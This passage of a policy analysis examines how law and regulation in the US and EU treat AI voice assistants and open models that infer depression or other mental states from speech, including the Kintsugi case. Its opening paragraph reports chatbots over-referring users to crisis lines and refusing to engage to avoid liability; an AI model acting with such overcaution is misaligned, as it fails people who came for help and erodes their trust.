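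Overreaction also happens within a conversation. Sending people to a crisis line when they only want to vent erodes their trust, according to *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems for caregivers. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026), whose authors include several Microsoft employees, argues that chatbots miss a chance to help people in crisis when they refuse to engage in order to avoid liability. Microsoft would benefit from lighter liability, but the concern is reasonable. OpenAI says that after a series of safety-minded replies, the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90%. That drop gave OpenAI less chance of noticing what she did next.

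### Possible remedies

Legislators could keep the duty to offer help but limit it to what people say, as the current laws mostly do. A company would then gain nothing by avoiding voice analysis, because the analysis would create no new obligation. The California State Assembly has considered a similar bill, the PAUSE Act, which would apply to statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. A duty limited in this way would miss people in danger who never say so, but that is acceptable while voice flags are mostly wrong.

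A safe harbour would protect a company from liability for honest mistakes if it followed an approved protocol. California already has something similar for therapists, who can satisfy their duty by making reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police. A safe harbour would weaken both incentives, because a company could look for danger without fearing liability for every flag and would not need to report everyone to protect itself. But companies might do the minimum and then stop improving. To prevent that, outside auditors would need to test the protocol regularly, but California removed the audit requirement from SB 243.

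Compensating people for false alarms would make over-reporting more expensive. In the invented example, paying $5,000 to each person wrongly reported would raise the threshold for a report from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. But many people would find it hard to prove that an alert was unjustified. A company facing claims over both false alarms and missed cases might also drop alerts altogether.

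Another approach is to alert only contacts whom users have named, as Trusted Contact does. This works better when the user is at risk than when other people are. The Tumbler Ridge shooter would have had little reason to name someone who might stop her, so a duty to report serious, explicit threats against others would still have to apply without the user's agreement.

The hardest case is a company that chooses not to check users' speech for signs of mental illness. Courts could ask what a reasonable company would have noticed, just as *Tarasoff* covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised. Applied too broadly, this test would push companies to install detectors that don't work. A safer rule would require only methods that researchers have shown to prevent harm in the setting where the company would use them. Under that rule, no company now has a duty to screen voices for depression,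 mania or psychosis. A successful trial could create that duty, which gives companies a reason not to fund one.

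## Who has the power to decide now: companies, regulators, lawmakers, clinicians and users

A company may choose to screen its users' voices even if it has no duty to. Someone then has to switch the feature on, set the threshold for a flag, see the result and act on it. A user who thinks the flag is wrong also needs someone to complain to. In a clinic, different people make these decisions and can check one another, but in a home one company makes nearly all of them.

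| Decision | Voice assistant at home | Screening tool in a US clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build the inference | The company | The developer |
| Whether to switch it on | The company, through its default settings; the user can change only what it lets them change | The clinic, and the patient if the clinic asks |
| Where to set the threshold | The company | The developer, with the FDA's agreement if the tool needs authorisation |
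| Who sees the result | The company, and anyone it chooses to tell | The clinician, and the patient if the clinician tells them |
| What to do about it | The company, or a contact the user has named | The clinician |
| Who hears an appeal | The company, and in Europe a data protection authority | The clinician, then the clinic's complaints process |

### What the companies have promised

In August 2024 OpenAI published a system card, or safety report, for GPT-4o, a model that let ChatGPT's voice mode take in sound directly. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse to guess traits that a voice cannot reveal, such as a speaker's intelligence, religion or criminal record. The model was supposed to hedge about traits that a voice might reveal, such as accent. The card's examples did not include mood or mental illness. The card describes only GPT-4o's training and does not commit OpenAI to training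 later models the same way.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid people to use its services to infer anyone's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. But these rules are for OpenAI's customers. OpenAI itself already monitors the content of ChatGPT conversations for signs of suicidal planning.

Amazon has given its assistant more access to customers' tone of voice while reducing their control over recordings. In April 2025 it announced Nova Sonic, a speech model that adapts its replies to how a person speaks, and an executive said that parts of it were already in Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa. A few weeks earlier, Amazon had removed a setting that let owners of some Echo devices stop recordings from leaving the device. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save their recordings, but they may then lose Voice ID, which distinguishes between people's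 voices. Without it, an assistant is more likely to mistake a guest's voice for its owner's.

Apple said in January 2025 that it had never used data from its assistant, Siri, to build marketing profiles, and had never sold the data. Google's privacy policy rules out personalised advertisements based on health. These promises about advertising address the fear that Amazon's patent raised, but a company could keep them and still treat a user differently for sounding depressed.

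These documents neither describe nor rule out an assistant that checks its users for a psychiatric condition. A company can also rewrite its own policies, so users who want a firmer limit need one set by law.

### Wellness product or medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) guidance, issued on 6 January, explains how the agency distinguishes the two. Companies may claim that a product helps people relax or manage stress, but they may not refer to a specific disease or a diagnostic threshold, or present the product as a way to screen for an illness.

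Suppose a speaker's software gives its owner a high score for depression. The company could have the speaker say any of these things:

- "You sound tense. Would you like a breathing exercise?" This is probably a wellness feature.
- "Your voice has been outside its usual range this week. It may help to talk to a health professional." This could also qualify, because the guidance allows such a suggestion if it names no disease and does not call the result abnormal.
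- "Your voice shows signs of depression." This names a disease, so the software would be a medical device.

All three sentences could come from the same score, and the least informative ones get the least scrutiny. The FDA does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, and it warns that a product covered by this policy has not been shown to be safe or effective just because it is covered.

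The guidance might not cover the second sentence. It does not allow ongoing alerts meant to manage a disease, and an assistant that repeated its suggestion every week might be doing that. The product must also be low-risk, and the FDA could decide that judging someone's mental state is not. The examples of permitted sensing are bodily measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate variability. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the update does not specifically address products that use AI, and that developers do not always know whether the policy covers them.

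Avoiding the word "diagnosis" would not be enough to escape regulation. At a hearing in November 2025, transcribed in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), agency official Jay Gupta said that mental health diagnostics include software that assesses or monitors a patient or predicts how an illness will develop. He also raised the case of a chatbot that analyses the user's voice during conversation. Users might not realise that it was making a medical assessment, so the FDA considers whether they know what information it uses.

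Software for clinicians may also be exempt as "clinical decision support". The law firm AGG's summary, *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, lists four conditions. The software must work with ordinary medical information, support the clinician's judgement without replacing it, and let the clinician review its reasoning. It also cannot analyse patterns from a "signal acquisition system". FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) quotes the FDA's description of such systems as taking "continuous, near-continuous, or otherwise streaming measurement". A microphone that samples a voice thousands of times a second seems to fit that description. Clinicians would also struggle to review the reasoning of a neural network that returns only a score.

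CITI Program, a training provider, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory", so the exemption would not cover a smart speaker that reports to its owner or the owner's sister.

Companies still describe their products as decision support. Canary Speech calls its voice model "clinical decision support to screen for Major Depressive Disorder and Generalized Anxiety Disorder", and leaves diagnosis to clinicians. The wellness policy does not seem to cover a product described as screening for two named disorders. Such software may be exempt as decision support, depending on how it works, but a statement that the clinician is responsible is not enough to exempt it.

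The position of general AI models is even less clear. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a tracker run by the maker of a mental health app, counted 1,614 authorised AI devices in September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition among them. Moen reports no public follow-up to the November hearing, overlooking the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on which the agency invited comments until 19 October 2026. However, the discussion paper changes no policy, and the FDA presents it only as a way to gather early views.

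### Kintsugi's attempt at authorisation

Kintsugi chose to have its depression detector regulated. Because nothing equivalent was on the market, it used the De Novo route, in which the FDA weighs the benefits and risks of a new type of low- to moderate-risk device and sets conditions. Later products of the same type can use a simpler route.

A company can ask the FDA for advice before it applies. Kintsugi did this four times between 2022 and 2025, and Chang's slides list the subjects. The first two meetings covered "ground truth", meaning what should count as the right answer when testing the software. The third covered the minimum sensitivity and specificity, and the fourth covered whether the tool would be useful in practice. In effect, the company and the regulator were negotiating how often the software could be wrong. The slides don't mention patients taking part in the meetings.

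The company ran out of money and closed in February 2026. Accounts of how far it had got appear to conflict:

- An undated award entry by Kintsugi lists "FDA De Novo pending".
- Chang's slides refer to a study "in its FDA De Novo submission", but at the hearing Chang said that the study "is being submitted".
- Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states that the company "never even got to file".
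- Hart (2026), in *It’s not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, a report for The Verge, writes that it ran out of funding "waiting for its final submission".

Kintsugi had most likely completed its preliminary meetings and was still preparing the full application when it closed. "Pending" could loosely describe that stage. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, says it does not know what happened in private, but its account fits Hart's. None of these sources describes a refusal, so the case is not evidence that the FDA rejected the software or found it sound.

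Nico reports in *4 Years in Limbo*, a newsletter about failed startups, that Kintsugi had spent more than $16 million of the $28 million it raised on the FDA process, and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish. Chang told Hart that much of the time went on teaching the FDA about AI, and government shutdowns caused further delay. Hart adds that the FDA's framework can force a company to freeze a model it would otherwise keep improving. This is less of a problem now that a company can include a plan for future changes in its application and, if the FDA accepts the plan, make those changes without applying again.

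Authorisation would not have guaranteed that anyone would pay for the tool. Pear Therapeutics had three authorised digital treatments and still filed for bankruptcy in 2023, according to Innolitics. Health insurers wanted evidence from ordinary practice, but companies like Pear had spent their money on the trials the FDA required. Insurers therefore influence which tools reach patients, although they don't rule on safety.

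Innolitics points out that Kintsugi could have called its software a wellness product, or added a notice that it was not for diagnosis. Nico thinks Kintsugi should have sold a wellness version first to pay for the clinical one. If other founders reach the same conclusion, the next voice detector may reach the public with less evidence than Kintsugi had.

### A detector without a company

In the letter announcing its closure, Kintsugi called the release of its work "a $30M gift to the global mental health community". People who download the model now make decisions that the company and the FDA had discussed for four years.

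*Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the document that accompanies Kintsugi's model, states that the developers trained the model on 863 hours of speech from about 35,000 people. The model works from sound alone and needs about 30 seconds of English speech from one person. The package includes tools for choosing a threshold. In one example, the code looks for the highest specificity possible when the software must catch at least 80% of cases and may give no verdict on up to 35% of people, limits that an employer could quickly change.

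Developers even decide what the labels mean. The software reports "severe depression" when its estimate corresponds to a PHQ-9 score of 15 or more, but on the questionnaire's usual scale, 15 to 19 is "moderately severe" and only 20 or above is "severe". A user who saw the word "severe" would not know that a developer had chosen a lower cutoff.

The document warns against diagnosis without clinical oversight and says that noise may reduce accuracy. It also lists "continuous monitoring" among the intended uses and calls the model "clinical-grade". A company that repeated "clinical-grade" in its advertising would lose the FDA's wellness exemption, which excludes products sold that way.

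*DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights* is a version of the detector for phones and other small devices. At 185 megabytes, it is about a quarter of the size of the original. It gave the same severity labels as the original on 20 test recordings, which shows that the compression worked but not that the labels were right. A person with depression could now run the detector on their own phone, set the threshold and keep the result private, which is the control that supporters of user choice want, but a suspicious husband could also run it on his wife's voicemails.

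Chang told Hart that "the more realistic risk is underuse, not misuse", because the organisations with most reason to abuse the model also face the highest barriers to using it. That may be true of a large insurer with lawyers and regulators, but not of the husband. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the records of training and testing that the FDA expects. A company that wanted to finish the FDA process Kintsugi started might therefore have to repeat much of that work, while a company that never meant to apply would not.

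### State laws

The main federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most companies that sell smart speakers. Some state laws cover part of what HIPAA leaves out.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers information about a consumer's mental health, including information a company infers from other data with an algorithm. If a smart speaker inferred a depression score from a request for jazz, the score would count as health data even though the request would not. A company needs consent to collect such data, unless collecting it is necessary for something the customer asked for, and separate consent to share it. Customers can sue companies that violate the law. It is less clear whether a score labelled "low mood" would count as health data, but the company would not be exempt just because the customer never mentioned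 their health.

California's privacy law treats inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information, and residents can ask a company what it has inferred about them. This gives users some power to see those inferences, but only if they suspect the company has made them.

The older Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and people can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. A profile that recognises a user's voice would probably count as a voiceprint. Software that scores a voice without identifying the speaker might not, so the law could place tighter limits on voice recognition, which protects guests, than on the detector itself.

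Illinois also passed a law on AI therapy in August 2025, which forbids licensed therapists to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". The law's definition of a licensed professional appears to leave out physicians, so a psychiatrist could use a voice detector that a psychologist could not. The ban fits poorly with the view that mental state should be inferred only within care, because it stops many trained professionals from using a tool that a wellness company could offer directly to the public. Illinois does prohibit companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional, but a smart speaker that reports a mood score and suggests a walk may not count as therapy.

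Other states have focused on what companies claim and sell. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care, and Utah restricts the sale of health information that users give to mental health chatbots. Many states now separately require crisis protocols, which depend on what a user says.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes measurements of behavior such as how they speak. A program that analyzes only a transcript would fall outside the definition, even though words are usually better evidence of depression than the sound of a voice.

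It is less obvious whether a psychiatric condition counts as an emotion. The Act's introductory text gives sadness, anger and excitement as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Depression is neither a passing emotion nor simply a physical state. A company could argue that software that estimates a score on a depression questionnaire does not infer emotion. That argument looks weak because the questionnaire asks about feeling down and hopeless. It is stronger for a program that measures disorganised speech in psychosis.

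Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads the exception narrowly. Its guidelines, published that month, give software for detecting burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains banned, which implies that detecting depression can count as inferring an emotion. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which have the final say, but a company that ignored them would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

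The Act allows emotion recognition outside work and education but attaches duties to it. In 2026, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is assessing them | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
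| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

Until December 2027, a company can sell a speaker that infers emotion in European homes without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it tells people it does so. The EDPB and EDPS wanted a general ban on inferring emotion, with exceptions for health and research. Lawmakers instead banned it only in places where a boss or teacher has power over the person assessed.

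The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies in full. It prohibits the use of health data unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's highest court has interpreted the protected categories broadly. In 2024 it ruled that an online order for medicines sold without a prescription can be health data, even if it is only probable that the customer will take them. In an earlier case against Meta, it held that the protection does not depend on whether the information is correct. By that reasoning, a voice assistant's inference that a user is depressed deserves the same protection even if it is wrong.

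### One product in three settings

If a company sells a program that scores 30 seconds of speech for depression, the rules that apply to the program depend on where it runs.

| Setting | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A home speaker | Medical device if it names depression; possibly a wellness product if it does not | Allowed with explicit consent and notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
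| An employer's wellness line | The same FDA test; disability law generally requires that such a check be voluntary unless the job demands it | Banned, unless it meets the narrow medical or safety exception |
| A psychiatric clinic | Medical device; health privacy law applies; Illinois restricts many therapists | Medical device that an outside body must normally assess; high-risk duties from August 2028 |

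In a European home, the company would need each owner's explicit consent, and probably each guest's, since a guest's score is health data too. If it described the program as a way to detect depression, it would also have to meet medical device rules. In all but a few American states, the company could avoid most of these requirements by saying the program detects "low energy" instead of "depression".

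The two systems differ most in the workplace. A European employer could not defend the wellness line by saying that calls were voluntary, because the ban makes no exception for consent. It might argue that an outside doctor ran the line for medical reasons, but the Commission's example of depression at work makes that argument difficult. In the United States, an employer could offer the same line as a voluntary benefit. A worker in Washington might have less protection on that line than at home, because the state's health data law, unlike California's privacy law, does not cover people acting as employees.

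In a psychiatric clinic, the program would face the most demanding checks before anyone used it, and a clinician could correct its mistakes. But the microphone would also record the clinician, who is at work. A European clinic that scored both voices would risk breaking the workplace ban, so it should make sure the software does not score its staff.

### Where nobody is accountable

Both the FDA's rules and the AI Act depend heavily on what a company intends its product to do. A general voice model that responds to tone may fall outside both, because nobody designed it to judge mental state and the company can say the product is for conversation. Unless someone tests the model with the same words in different tones, nobody outside the company will know that it is inferring mental state, and the company may not know either.

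There is also a gap in accountability when a developer disappears, as the Cincinnati Enquirer found with the maker of Clairity, the school counselling app. The licence for Kintsugi's model lets anyone adapt it, so a person harmed by a bad result may have to trace that result through a phone app and a compressed copy of the model to a company that has closed.

When an institution is still involved, its staff tend to end up with the responsibility. Khawaja, the health researcher who surveyed clinicians and patients about voice AI, calls this "ethics dumping", according to Stubbs. A nurse who receives a score cannot inspect the training data or change the threshold, but if she ignores a true flag or acts on a false one, her name is the one in the patient's file.

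Appeals are the weakest point. A European user can ask a company to correct inaccurate data and can complain to a regulator if it refuses. But a score is an estimate, and the company can reply that it recorded its estimate accurately. To show that the estimate was wrong, the user would have to prove that she was not depressed on a particular evening, probably by asking a psychiatrist to assess her months later. A guest who never knew that the speaker had scored him would not know to challenge the score.
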